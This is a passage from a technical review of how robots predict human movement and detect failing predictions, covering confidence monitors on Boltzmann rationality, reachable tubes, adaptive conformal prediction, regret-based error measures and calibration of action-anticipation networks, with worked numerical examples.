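The guarantees of both designs hold only if the other driver keeps within the chosen limits and the vehicle models are accurate. Under these conditions, a robot outside the backward tube can still avoid a collision within the horizon, and one that stays outside the forward tube does not need to take evasive action. Neither guarantee includes a probability that the driver will keep within the limits.

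The horizon also has to be long enough for the robot to finish its escape manoeuvre. Tian and colleagues use two seconds, which would be too short in the car-following example. The gap there shrinks by only 4 metres during the first two seconds of hard braking, so a gap of 5 metres would count as safe with a two-second tube. But after two seconds the robot would still be moving 4 metres per second faster than the other car, and would go on to hit it.

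In the same example, the gap the robot needs depends heavily on the choice of tube. The backward tube requires 8.3 metres with the driver's full range of braking. The forward tube includes the other car's current position, so a robot that has to stay out of the whole tube must be able to stop before the point where the other car is now, which takes 33.3 metres. With the planner from the two case studies, a robot at 20 metres per second would start to brake for any car within about 60 metres ahead of it, even one travelling at the same speed. This design is better suited to crossing traffic than to following a car.

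However, the forward tube is easier to learn because it describes only the other driver's movement. Nakamura and Bansal could use the dimensions they saved to cover a continuous range of predictions. But the tube is now the output of a neural network, which may introduce its own errors. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, points out that learned safety controllers have no guarantee until they are verified.

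Both papers assume the robot has the exact positions and speeds of both cars. Bajcsy suggests adding a margin to the tube in proportion to the measurement uncertainty. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) makes the robot's estimate and its uncertainty part of the state, so the unsafe set grows as the uncertainty increases. This addresses errors about where a person is now, which are separate from errors about what the person will do.

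### When the driver takes a discarded action

If the robot car, travelling at 20 metres per second, has ruled out the driver ahead braking harder than 7 m/s², it needs a gap of 4.8 metres and keeps 5. A child then runs into the road, and the driver ahead brakes at 8 m/s². Even if the robot brakes fully at the same moment, it hits the other car 2.2 seconds later at a relative speed of about 4.5 metres per second.

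A sudden fall in β does not help here, because by the time the robot restores the full tube, it is already inside the tube and braking as hard as it can. In the U-turn, by contrast, the robot was 2.5 seconds from the stop line when it detected danger, and had enough room to act on the warning. A confidence monitor can protect against a discarded action only if the robot sees signs that the model is wrong before it gives up the space it would need.

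A long stretch of predictable driving makes this problem worse. If the robot uses 100 trajectories and its belief in low β has fallen to 5%, it gives hard braking a probability of about 0.0005 and discards it. The belief can fall further because the update that Tian and colleagues describe has no fading step. Fading would preserve some belief in low β, but the right amount of fading depends on the threshold. In the earlier example, fading kept the belief in low β at 5% or more. With 40 trajectories, that would be enough to keep every action's probability above the 0.001 threshold, so the tube would never shrink.

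The threshold also does not limit the total probability of the trajectories that the robot discards, because it applies to each one separately. Suppose the threshold is 0.001 and 400 of 500 trajectories each have a probability of 0.0009. The robot discards all 400, although there is a 36% chance that the driver will follow one of them. Many of these trajectories may still fall within the limits set by the other 100, so the real gap in protection could be much smaller.

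Hu's 2026 paper examines a related design that rules out whole types of people instead of single trajectories. In its main example, a self-driving car is unsure whether someone crossing the road is a pedestrian or riding a Segway. The controller protects against speeds of up to 2 metres per second for a pedestrian and up to 8 for a rider. If the probability of one type falls below 20%, the controller ignores the actions that only that type can take. When the probability of a pedestrian is above 80%, the controller therefore stops protecting against speeds between 2 and 8 metres per second.

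Hu acknowledges that wrong or delayed inference can cause catastrophic failures, and tests the controller before use with a form of conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set bounds that hold at a chosen rate. The test simulates runs from randomly sampled starting states and counts the failures. If 459 runs produce no failures, for example, the failure rate from such starting states is at most 1%, with 99% confidence. Hu tests and uses the controller only where inference should be reliable, to avoid shrinking the safe region everywhere because inference fails in a few places.

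In a simulation of a car and a person crossing, this approach certified a substantially larger safe region than the standard test. But the result applies only to the simulated behaviour, and a real person may act differently. In the same example, a simulated opponent trying to cause a crash learned to move so that the car's belief stayed split almost evenly between the possible types, which made it hard for the car to identify the right one in time.

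## How long can a wrong model go unnoticed, and what does the monitor miss?

A confidence monitor can react only to what a person has already done, so the robot keeps planning with a model that no longer fits until enough evidence has built up. The delay depends on how confident the robot was beforehand and how strongly each new action counts against the model.

### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule turns into a running sum if the robot expresses its belief as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of a hypothesis. With two possible values of β, 0.1 and 2, each action changes the log-odds like this:

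$$\log\frac{b^{+}(2)}{b^{+}(0.1)} = \log\frac{b(2)}{b(0.1)} + \log\frac{P(u \mid x;\, 2, \theta)}{P(u \mid x;\, 0.1, \theta)}$$

The last term is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. It is positive if the action was more probable under β = 2 and negative if it was more probable under β = 0.1. An action that is equally probable under both does not change the monitor's confidence, however odd the action looks.

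In the earlier example, a person stands 4 metres west of her supposed goal and walks north, and here the monitor applies no fading. A belief of 0.50 in β = 2 corresponds to log-odds of 0, a belief of 0.90 to 2.20, and a belief of 0.99 to 4.60.

| Step north | Change in log-odds | Belief in β = 2, from 0.50 | From 0.90 | From 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.06 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Second | −1.45 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
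| Third | −1.72 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Fourth | −1.93 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

The belief falls below one half after one step if it starts at 0.50, two steps if it starts at 0.90 and four steps if it starts at 0.99. At a walking speed of 1 metre per second, those four steps take four seconds. Later steps are stronger evidence because each one takes her more directly away from the goal.

A sharper deviation is easier to detect. A first step west lowers the log-odds by 2.72, so two steps west are enough for detection even if the belief starts at 0.99. A gradual deviation can be much harder. If she alternates between steps east and north, the steps east cancel most of the evidence from the steps north. After two of each, she is 2 metres north of the expected path, but a belief that started at 0.90 has only fallen to 0.81.

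The values of β on the robot's list matter as much as her behaviour does. If the high value were 1 instead of 2, she would have to take four steps north from a belief of 0.90 and seven from 0.99. If it were 10, one step would be enough in either case.

Measuring her position more often does not necessarily help either. If the robot divides each metre into ten 10-centimetre steps and keeps the same two values of β, the first metre north lowers the log-odds by only 0.32 instead of 1.06. Directions differ less in value over a short step, so even β = 2 gives the first step north a probability of 25%, compared with 30% for a step east. Designers who change the measurement rate therefore have to choose the values of β again.

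### False alarms and fading

People who follow the model also sometimes take unlikely steps. If a person really chooses her steps according to β = 2, a run of unlikely steps can still make the robot wrongly lose confidence in that value.

Without fading, there is a limit on how often this happens. If β = 2 is correct, the likelihood ratio in favour of β = 0.1, calculated over all her steps so far, averages 1 across all the walks she might take, however long she walks. The chance that it ever reaches 99 is therefore at most 1 in 99. A starting belief of 0.99 in β = 2 will drop below one half in at most about 1% of walks, and a starting belief of 0.90 in at most about 11%. A higher starting belief reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay.

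This limit disappears once the robot discounts old evidence. Suppose again that she takes ten steps east, from 14 metres to 4 metres west of her goal, and then turns north. The table shows how the fading rate ε changes the result. The last column gives the chance that her next step alone takes the belief below one half if she instead keeps following β = 2.

| ε | Belief in β = 2 after ten steps east | Steps north until it is below one half | Chance of a false alarm on the next step |
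|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99997 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.997 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 2 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 1 | 18.7% |

At ε = 0.1, any step west causes a false alarm. A person who follows the model steps west about 1.5% of the time, so a 50-step walk has about a 50% chance of at least one false alarm. At ε = 0.5, any step other than east causes a false alarm.

The formula in Bajcsy's thesis implies that a smaller ε makes the belief respond more slowly. This agrees with her remark that a higher ε returns the belief to its starting point more quickly, but in a later passage she writes that a small ε makes the belief respond arbitrarily fast.

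False alarms in this example are brief. After a step west at ε = 0.1, the belief is 0.45, and two steps east bring it back to 0.87. A false alarm may send a drone on a short detour, while a missed deviation may end in a collision, so there is good reason to accept some false alarms. But a robot in a busy corridor may hardly move if its monitor raises a false alarm every minute.

### Treating the belief as part of the state

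The grid example follows one particular walk. To find the longest or shortest delay over all the walks a person might take, Bansal and colleagues combine her position and the robot's belief into a single state. Each action she takes then changes both parts, the position through the model of her movement and the belief through Bayes' rule. In continuous time, the belief changes at the rate

$$\dot{b} = \gamma\,(b^{+} - b) + k(b)$$

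Here b is the current belief and b⁺ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after the latest observation. The number γ represents how often observations arrive, and k(b) represents changes in what the person intends. If γ is zero, the robot sees nothing and only k(b) affects the belief.

Engineers can use the methods that compute a forward reachable tube to compute which combinations of position and belief the person's actions could produce. They choose a hypothesis to treat as true, allow only actions that are reasonably probable under it, and find the fastest and slowest ways those actions could raise the robot's belief in that hypothesis to, say, 0.9.

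In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a robot assumes that a person either walks nearly straight ahead or moves in completely random directions. The first model is correct, but the robot starts out 90% confident in the second. It needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90% confident in the correct model. It takes the shortest time if she walks exactly straight, and the longest if she keeps walking at an angle that is only just probable enough for the analysis to include. The paper gives this angle as 15 degrees, although its stated distribution and threshold put it nearer 13.

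These figures measure how long a robot takes to regain trust in a correct model, so they apply after a false alarm as well as after a bad starting belief. They also depend on γ. With ordinary step-by-step updates, two observations of her walking exactly straight would be enough to restore that trust, because each is about 25 times as probable under the correct model.

### The shortest possible delay

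In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) apply the same idea to a confidence monitor. Their simulated robot expects a person in a bookshop to walk to the door. It considers two values of β, 0 and 1, and they calculate the shortest time in which it could become 90% sure that β is 0. The person can walk at 0.6 metres per second or stand still, and the calculation allows her any action, including the one that would make the robot sure soonest.

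When the robot started with an even belief, the shortest detection time ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds across 1,010 starting positions. In that time, the robot makes two to six observations and the person could walk roughly 0.5 to 1.6 metres. In a second set of calculations, with eight starting beliefs, detection took longer when the robot began with more confidence in its model.

The differences between positions came largely from the shape of the room. In the open space near the door, she can walk away from it, which the model does not expect. In a cramped corner, the shelves leave her only a few directions to move in, and each could lead to the door or to somewhere else. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that a robot should be more cautious around people in tight spaces. They also warn that a robot cannot react soon enough if it replans more slowly than the shortest detection time.

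Replanning faster than that does not guarantee safety, because a real person has no reason to choose the most revealing action. There is also no useful upper limit on how long detection can take, because someone who means to go elsewhere but happens to follow the route to the door would never lower the robot's confidence.

There is a limit to how long a wrong model can go unnoticed if one of the robot's hypotheses is right and the person's actions fit it reasonably well. Bajcsy and colleagues use this limit to plan a left turn for a simulated self-driving car. An oncoming driver will either go straight or turn left. The car follows a plan that is safe in both cases until a branching time, then commits to a plan for one of them. If it branches before the driver's choice is clear, it may have no safe plan left.

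The experiment compared three planners. One protected against both possibilities throughout, another branched after 0.33 seconds, and the third branched after the longest time the car might need to become 90% sure. The experiment varied the starting speeds, the driver's goal and the car's initial belief.

| Planner | Initial belief | Average distance left to the car's goal | Average closest distance between the cars |
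|---|---|---|---|
| Protects against both | Not used | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| Branches at 0.33 seconds | Correct | 5.13 m | 0.19 m |
| Branches at 0.33 seconds | Even | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| Branches at 0.33 seconds | Wrong | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
| Branches at the longest time | Correct | 2.33 m | 0.58 m |
| Branches at the longest time | Even | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |
| Branches at the longest time | Wrong | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |

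A negative distance means that the cars overlapped. The early branching time led to collisions when the initial belief was even or wrong, while the calculated time kept the average distance almost the same for every initial belief. However, the standard deviations for the calculated time were about 0.8 metres, which is larger than the averages, so individual runs may still have ended in collisions. The early branching time was meant to show what can go wrong, so it is not a strong baseline. With the calculated time, there would be no guarantee if the driver did something else entirely, such as stopping in the middle of the intersection.

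The starting guess matters for other learning methods too. In another example from the same paper, the robot used gradient descent, which adjusts an estimate in small steps, to learn how much weight a person gave to avoiding obstacles rather than reaching her goal. Starting from a guess of 0.9, the robot needed at least 4.7 seconds to learn that the true weight was 0.1. Shelves blocked the direct route, so even someone who cared mostly about her goal had to walk around them at first, which looked like a strong preference for avoiding obstacles. Starting from 0.25, the robot could learn any other weight within 2.2 seconds.

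### A predictor that does not wait for a warning

Bansal and colleagues also use the combined state in their robust predictor. The predictor applies the rule mentioned earlier, excluding any action with a probability below a threshold δ and treating the others as equally possible. It then finds every position the person could reach through the remaining actions.

Suppose a robot models a person as walking to one of two doors, A on the left or B on the right. Each step takes her forward to the left, straight ahead or forward to the right. The model gives these steps probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% if she is heading for A, and 5%, 25% and 70% if she is heading for B. She is actually walking to a window midway between the doors.

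An ordinary Bayesian predictor assumes that she is heading for the same door throughout. For either door, it gives her only a 0.14% chance of still being on the middle line after ten steps, because steps toward the door should outnumber the rest. A planner with a 1% limit would therefore treat the middle line as safe, even though she will be there. The robust predictor with δ = 0.2 still includes the middle line among the places she might be, because a step straight ahead has a probability of 25%, which is above δ, whichever door she is heading for.

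The robust predictor still leaves some movements out. If the person steps left, the belief that her goal is door A rises from 50% to 93%, and the probability that she then steps right falls to 9%, so the predictor excludes that step. It has to update the belief inside the prediction because, as Bajcsy explains, using the starting belief for every future step would in effect let her choose a new goal each time.

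Bansal and colleagues simulated a person walking to a goal missing from the robot's list, midway between two listed goals. A robot with the ordinary Bayesian predictor collided with the person, while one with the robust predictor went around safely. They repeated the scenario using a small wheeled robot (a TurtleBot 2) and a human participant, with the same result. When the robot instead guarded against everything the person could do, it had to leave the test area to stay clear of the predicted positions. These tests demonstrate only one kind of error and do not show how often the robust predictor would fail.

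Unlike a confidence monitor, it has no delay for the errors it covers, because the robot never relied on the exact probabilities. Bansal and colleagues state the condition for this: every action that is at least δ-probable under the person's true behaviour must also be at least δ-probable under the robot's current belief. A person suddenly turning back may break this condition, and so may setting δ too high. With δ = 0.3, the predictor in the example would exclude steps straight ahead and miss the window again.

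Each new hypothesis also makes the calculation harder by adding a dimension. A walking person's position has two dimensions, and a belief over two goals adds a third. With five goals there are six, which is about the limit for grid methods.

### What the monitor misses

The most dangerous gap is behaviour that matches the model until the critical moment. In the planning example, the drone accepted a point 2 metres behind the person because its belief in β = 2 was 0.97. Suppose she then turns round. With ε = 0.1, her first step west cuts the belief to 0.45, and the planner rejects the point. But she will reach it in one second, and the drone can move only 0.25 metres in each direction in that time. The monitor reacted to the first evidence that the model was wrong, but her earlier steps had only raised the robot's confidence.

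A wrong hypothesis can also fit the person's movements by chance. Suppose she takes two steps north to get around a spill and will then turn back toward her goal in the east. If the robot's list also includes a goal to the north, its total belief in β = 2 rises to 0.83, as in the earlier example with two goals. It then gives a step east a probability of 11%, compared with 31% if the eastern goal were the only one on its list. Adding a plausible goal has made the robot more confident, even though it predicts her next step less well.

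Sensing errors look like odd behaviour because the robot infers each action from two successive positions. Suppose a person is standing still and the tracker places her a metre too far north for one reading. That wrong position is the end of one action and the start of the next, so the robot sees a step north followed by a step south, and its belief in β = 2 falls from 0.90 to 0.64.

Fisac and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using a motion-capture system, and they note that a more realistic setting would need other sensors, such as lidar. At the system's 235 readings per second, a person walking at 1 metre per second moves only about 4 millimetres between readings. A measurement error of that size can reverse the person's apparent direction, so the robot has to compare positions further apart in time or smooth the data. Smoothing removes some false alarms, but it can hide the start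 of a real turn.

### When noise and misspecification need different responses

Erratic behaviour and a gap in the model both lower β, the monitor's confidence in the model, so a woman who wanders while reading her phone can look much like one who is avoiding a spill that the model leaves out. In Tian and colleagues' test without a model of the robot's influence on the driver, confidence was low even when the driver was cooperating.

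For collision avoidance, the robot may not need to know the cause. In both cases it cannot predict her next step well, so it should leave more room. This argument is good for the next moment or two but weaker further ahead, because the Boltzmann model treats each step as a separate random choice. At β = 0, each of the four directions has a probability of 25%, so the chance of four steps north in a row is 0.4%. A drone with a 1% limit could therefore plan to cross the spot 4 metres north of her in four seconds' time. That plan is reasonable if she is wandering at random, but she will be on that spot if she is walking steadily north to a goal the robot doesn't know about.

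The argument fails when a robot is learning preferences, because noise and misspecification need different responses. If a person's demonstrations are clumsy, more of them will help, since the errors tend to cancel out. But more demonstrations can't help if the robot's model lacks the feature the person cares about, so the robot should ask what is missing or stop learning from the demonstrations.

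In an example from Bobu and colleagues, the robot's belief distinguishes an imperfect demonstration from a missing feature. A person guided a robot arm to keep a cup close to the table, and the arm had a feature for this. The movement was imperfect, so β was lower than for a computer-optimised demonstration, but the arm still identified the right preference. In the earlier example of a missing feature, it could not identify any preference. A clumsier demonstration would look more like the missing-feature case.

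If the arm treats a missing feature as noise, it may learn a preference the person does not have, but if it treats a clumsy demonstration as unexplainable, it throws away what the person was trying to teach.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that the arm could multiply the cost of a movement under each preference by the corresponding β, so that it prioritizes the parts of the task it is most confident about. But if every preference has the same low β, the arm chooses the same movement it would have chosen without the multiplication.

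## What other methods detect failing predictions of people?

To estimate β, a robot needs a formula for how likely each action is. Many robots predict people with a neural network that outputs one future path and no probabilities, so they cannot use a low β to spread probability more evenly across actions. Several other methods work with such networks. Some measure how far off the predictions have been, while others check whether an error affected the robot, whether the scene is unlike the training data, or whether the network's confidence estimates are accurate.

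### Sizing a region from past errors

Conformal prediction draws a region around each predicted position and sets its size from the predictor's past errors. Suppose a robot has 99 recorded errors, each the distance between where someone was predicted to be and where they were, and its designers accept a miss rate of 5%. The radius is then the 95th smallest error. In general, with k past errors and an accepted miss rate δ, the radius is the pth smallest, where

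$$p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. The rule works because, if the new error and the 99 old ones all arise in the same way, the new one is equally likely to take any place when the 100 are ordered from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. With fewer than 19 past errors, a radius equal to the largest one would have less than a 95% chance of covering the new error, so the rule makes the radius infinite.

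This argument doesn't depend on how the predictor works. A bad predictor gets a large radius, but the region still contains the person at the chosen rate. The Boltzmann predictions described earlier don't guarantee that rate.

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that keeps the robot outside these regions. It limits the miss rate over a whole journey by dividing the allowed rate equally among the time steps. A limit of 5% over 20 steps leaves 0.25% for each step, which requires at least 399 recorded walks.

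They tested the planner in two simulations. In the first, a mobile robot moved among three pedestrians controlled by ORCA. They used 2,000 walks to set the radius of the regions, which then contained the pedestrians at all 20 steps in 498 of 500 new walks. The theory requires about 475. In the second, a self-driving car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians and came closer to them than the safety distance in one of 100 runs.

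The regions were larger than necessary because dividing the miss rate among the steps allows for the worst case, in which no two misses happen in the same walk. The car's result is not a direct test of the theory, because Lindemann and colleagues used the smallest radius found at any time for each prediction distance and let the planner relax the distance constraint when it could not find a solution.

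### When the robot changes what people do

The rule assumes the errors are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Errors from people walking past an empty loading bay may not be exchangeable with errors from people walking past a robot. Someone who sees the robot coming may stop or step aside, and the recordings contain no such reactions.

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's movements do not affect the pedestrians, and say this is approximately true of a car that drives conservatively. They acknowledge that the assumption can fail when a robot gets too close to someone. This is a problem because a small prediction region lets the robot come closer, which gives people more reason to react. One remedy they suggest is a more cautious version of conformal prediction that remains valid if behaviour changes by no more than a set amount.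 The designers would still have to decide how large a change to allow for.

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) addresses the problem by alternating between planning and prediction. The robot makes a plan, predicts how people will move given that plan, sizes the regions for those predictions, and then revises the plan. In simulated crowds, the method struck a good balance between travelling efficiently and keeping out of people's way. The paper leaves tests with real people, and what to do when the planner finds no solution, for future work.

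Even when errors are exchangeable, the guarantee holds only on average over everyone the robot meets. Suppose that 4% of people at a crossing run, and that the prediction regions miss every runner and no walkers. The overall miss rate of 4% satisfies a guarantee of at most 5%, but the guarantee doesn't protect the runners. Ordinary conformal prediction also sets the radius in advance and does not monitor individuals, so the radius stays the same however strangely a person behaves.

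### Regions that widen after a miss

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, adjust the regions while the robot runs. Their robot keeps a working miss rate, δₜ, which it uses to choose the radius, and changes it after every observation:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma\,(\delta - e_t)$$

Here δ is the target rate, γ is the step size, and eₜ is 1 if the person was outside the region (a miss) and 0 if they were inside (a hit). With a target of 0.05 and a step size of 0.02, a miss lowers the working rate from 0.050 to 0.031, and each hit raises it by 0.001. It therefore takes 19 hits to make up for one miss, which matches the target of one miss in every 20 predictions.

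We can compare this with β using the earlier example of the person who walks east and then turns north, one metre at a time. Suppose that when she turns, the last 99 errors were all under 0.3 metres and the working rate is 0.050. If the robot predicts another step east each time, each step north ends √2 metres, or about 1.41 metres, from the predicted position. The robot adds each new error to its list and drops the oldest.

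| Steps north | Working rate | Error that sets the radius | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | 95th smallest | Under 0.3 m |
| One | 0.031 | 97th smallest | Under 0.3 m |
| Two | 0.012 | 99th smallest | 1.41 m |

The first miss hardly changes the radius, because nearly all the errors on the list are still small. After the second miss, the region includes a further step north. The confidence monitor with ε = 0.1 also took two steps to lower its belief in the high β below one half.

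A third miss would lower the working rate below zero, where the theory requires an infinite region. Dixit and colleagues instead cap the radius at the largest physically possible error, so the robot guards against everything the person could do.

A long predictable stretch also makes this method slower to react. If the person stands still and the robot scores 200 hits in a row, the working rate rises to 0.25 and the radius falls to the 75th smallest error. It would then take nine misses instead of two before a large error set the radius. A bigger step size shortens the delay but makes the size of the regions fluctuate more. Dixit and colleagues therefore run several step sizes at once, from 0.0008 to 0.13 in their main test, and give more weight to those that have recently worked best.

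### What the long-run guarantee leaves open

Dixit and colleagues prove that the average miss rate approaches the target over time, even if the person's behaviour changes. With the numbers above, the miss rate over T predictions can exceed 5% by at most 3.5/T, so at most 53 of 1,000 predictions can miss.

The guarantee doesn't restrict when those misses occur, so a robot could meet its target by predicting people well at a distance and badly whenever they come near. At 20 predictions a second, the rate in the test, 53 misses in a row would last 2.65 seconds, long enough for a robot to pass someone in a corridor.

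The proof also covers only predictions one step ahead, which at that rate is a twentieth of a second. The robot can't score a forecast for three seconds ahead until three seconds have passed, so it sizes its current long-range region using forecasts it made before the person's latest change in behaviour.

Dixit and colleagues tested their method on a simulated drone dodging a frisbee, with 1,000 simulations at each target rate. At a target of 5%, the drone avoided the frisbee every time its planner found a solution, as it did with two other methods of estimating uncertainty. It passed closer on average with their method (2.74, compared with 4.97 and 4.25, in units the paper does not give), so the regions were less cautious. But the planner found a solution in only 80.9% of cases, compared with 90.3% and 97.6%, and the avoidance results exclude the remaining cases. Dixit and colleagues attribute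 the missing solutions to sudden changes in the size of the regions when the step size is too large. A region that widens abruptly can leave the robot with no acceptable route when it needs one.

Later work uses the adaptive regions in other planners. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the regions from Dixit and colleagues' predictor to build "shields", which restrict the actions a planner may choose. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents two more planning methods based on conformal prediction. Two 2026 papers, *CoCoNav* and *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, continue the work on crowds. An ellipse suits walking people better than a circle if the predictor misjudges their speed more often than their direction, because the robot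 can leave extra room ahead of someone without blocking the space beside them.

### Counting only the errors that matter

A robot can mispredict what someone will do without this affecting its own behaviour. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) describes three wrong predictions by a robot car. In the first, the car predicts that some parked cars will turn, and the error doesn't affect its driving. In the second, it predicts that a stranded truck will move off, and hits it. In the third, it predicts that nearby cars will change lanes, and drives inefficiently to avoid them. A detector that measures only the size of the prediction error would flag all three.

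In *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022) developed a detector that runs while the car is driving. It works out how prediction errors affect the quality of the car's plan and raises an alarm only when the effect is harmful. It comes with measures of how often it raises false alarms and how often it misses harmful errors.

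Nakamura and colleagues instead look back at recorded encounters and ask how much better the robot could have done if it had known what people were going to do. The usual measure is regret, the reward of the best plan in hindsight minus the reward of the plan the robot carried out. They found that rewards are hard to compare between scenes. For example, the car's regret was slightly higher in a simulation where it swerved aggressively to avoid traffic at an intersection (11.7) than in one where it hit a stopped truck (11.4).

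They therefore replace rewards with probabilities:

$$\text{Regret} = \max_{a} P(a \mid \text{what people did}) - P(\hat{a} \mid \text{what people did})$$

Here â is the plan the robot carried out, and P is the probability that its planner would choose a plan if it were given what people actually did. For a planner that uses rewards, P is a Boltzmann model of the robot with β set to 1. Suppose the robot could have gone around someone, slowed down or gone straight on, and that the rewards in hindsight are 0, −1 and −5. The probabilities are then 73%, 27% and 0.5%. The robot's regret is 0.72 if it went straight on and 0.46 if it slowed down. On this scale, the crash with the truck scores 0.56 and the swerve scores 0.34.

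The new measure also has a problem, because the probabilities it assigns to plans must add up to one. If ten plans are equally good and the robot chooses an eleventh that causes a crash, each of the ten has a probability of only about 10%, so the regret cannot be higher than that. A crash that the robot could have avoided in ten ways therefore scores lower than one it could have avoided in only one way.

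Regret can also be low when a wrong prediction happens to do no harm. In one trial by Nakamura and colleagues, a small wheeled robot wrongly predicted that a nearby pedestrian would walk straight ahead but still reached its goal. Its regret was low, although the same error from a slightly different position might have caused a collision. Moreover, the robot can calculate regret only after it has seen what people did, which is too late for a warning.

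The measure is more useful for choosing training data. In 96 simulated driving scenes, retraining the predictor on the high-regret encounters, which made up 23% of the data, worked about as well as retraining it on all the data.

β inference falls somewhere between these approaches. It reacts to any unlikely action, including one by a person walking away on the far side of the room. But in the drone system, lower confidence changes the plan only if the wider prediction reaches the drone's route.

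### Unfamiliar scenes

Another group of detectors compares the current scene with the predictor's training data. Some estimate how many training examples lie close to the scene, and others use a network trained to output high uncertainty when few training examples are similar. These detectors can give a warning before anyone does anything unexpected, which neither β inference nor adaptive conformal prediction can do.

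However, these detectors complement a check on people's behaviour but cannot replace it, because a network may predict people badly in a building from its training data and well in a new one. In the coffee example, the drone cannot detect the spill, so the room looks familiar until the person turns.

### Why a network's own confidence needs correcting

A network that chooses from a list of possible actions assigns each one a probability. The highest probability works as a measure of confidence only if the network is calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) study robots' confidence in their own success and note that modern networks are still often miscalibrated, especially on tasks unlike their training data.

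Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026) show in *When to Act* how large the error can be. They are developing a device to support the movements of people with tremor or ataxia, a disorder of coordination. The device has to predict whether the user is about to reach, cut or pour, because supporting the wrong movement could throw them off balance. They trained a network on recordings of 32 people in kitchens. It uses two seconds of gaze, hand and scene data, ending half a second before an action, to predict which of 21 types of action will follow.

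The network was right 40% of the time. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was about 0.40. Since it was overconfident, its stated confidence must have averaged around 80%.

A simple correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the network's scores by one number before turning them into probabilities. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. Dividing the scores by 3 changes these to 53%, 27% and 20%, and the same action remains the most likely. This is the same as multiplying the scores by a β of one third. But engineers set the number once from recordings, while a confidence monitor keeps updating β for the person the robot is observing.

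Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error to 0.071. A more flexible correction, which fits a rising curve from confidence to actual accuracy, reduced it to 0.039. Accuracy stayed at about 40% in both cases.

The device helps only when its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise follows the user's movement without adding force. In a replay of the recordings with a threshold of 0.5, 62% of its actions were correct using the raw confidence and 80% using the corrected confidence. The paper calls this a 47% improvement, which is the fall in the share of wrong actions, from 38% to 20%. The share of correct actions rose by 29%. The corrected device also acted on fewer than half of the occasions, and a much higher threshold on the raw confidence might have achieved some of the same gain. The main benefit of the correction is that a threshold of 0.5 now means roughly that the device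 acts only when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

Gaus and colleagues have not yet tested the system on a working device, and the people in the recordings moved more smoothly than its intended users do. A correction fitted to the recorded movements may not work for someone with a tremor.

Doing nothing is a safe default for this device, so it can wait until its confidence is fairly high. A drone in someone's path can't safely wait, so it needs an estimate of where the person might go even when no prediction is likely to be right.

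Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a general-purpose model that takes images and text. They gave it video clips from just before an action and asked it five times per clip for the ten most likely next actions. They then tried several ways of combining the answers. The simplest method measures confidence in an action as the share of the five runs that agree on it.

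| Recordings | Method | First choice correct | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGTEA Gaze+ | Single answer | 16.0% | 0.24 |
| EGTEA Gaze+ | Vote of five | 16.2% | 0.60 |
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 | Single answer | 2.6% | 0.25 |
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 | Vote of five | 3.0% | 0.60 |

Voting barely changed accuracy but made calibration much worse. The model often repeated the same wrong answer, and the vote turned this consistency into high confidence. The robot in the earlier two-door example became almost certain of a wrong goal in a similar way.

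Du and colleagues tested only one lightweight model from 2025, and larger or newer models may do better. They also simulated the robot's decisions instead of using a real robot. Still, their result is a good reason not to treat agreement between a model's repeated answers as evidence that the answers are right.

### A robot that corrects its own misreadings

A robot can also act on a guess about what someone wants and keep checking that guess. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that helps a person assemble four pairs of electrical connectors. The person lines up the parts and the arm pushes them together. If a push fails, the person reaches for the arm and guides it by hand.

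The arm tracks the person's wrist and updates the probabilities of which part they are working on and whether they want to take hold of the arm. Every thirtieth of a second, it allows a 1% chance that the person's intention has changed, which serves much the same purpose as fading does for β. If the probability that the person wants to guide the arm stays above 90% for half a second, the arm moves toward their hand.

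Sometimes this is a mistake, because the person was only reaching past the arm. As the arm approaches, it therefore uses the hand's movement to judge whether the person is still reaching for it or is heading for one of the work areas. If the probability that the person is heading for a work area stays above 80% for a second, the arm goes back to its own task.

Ten people tried the arm with and without this correction, along with two simpler versions. In trials with at least one misreading, the averages were:

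| | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 202 s | 178 s |
| Force used by the person | 1.72 N | 1.02 N |
| Energy used by the person | 20.5 J | 9.3 J |

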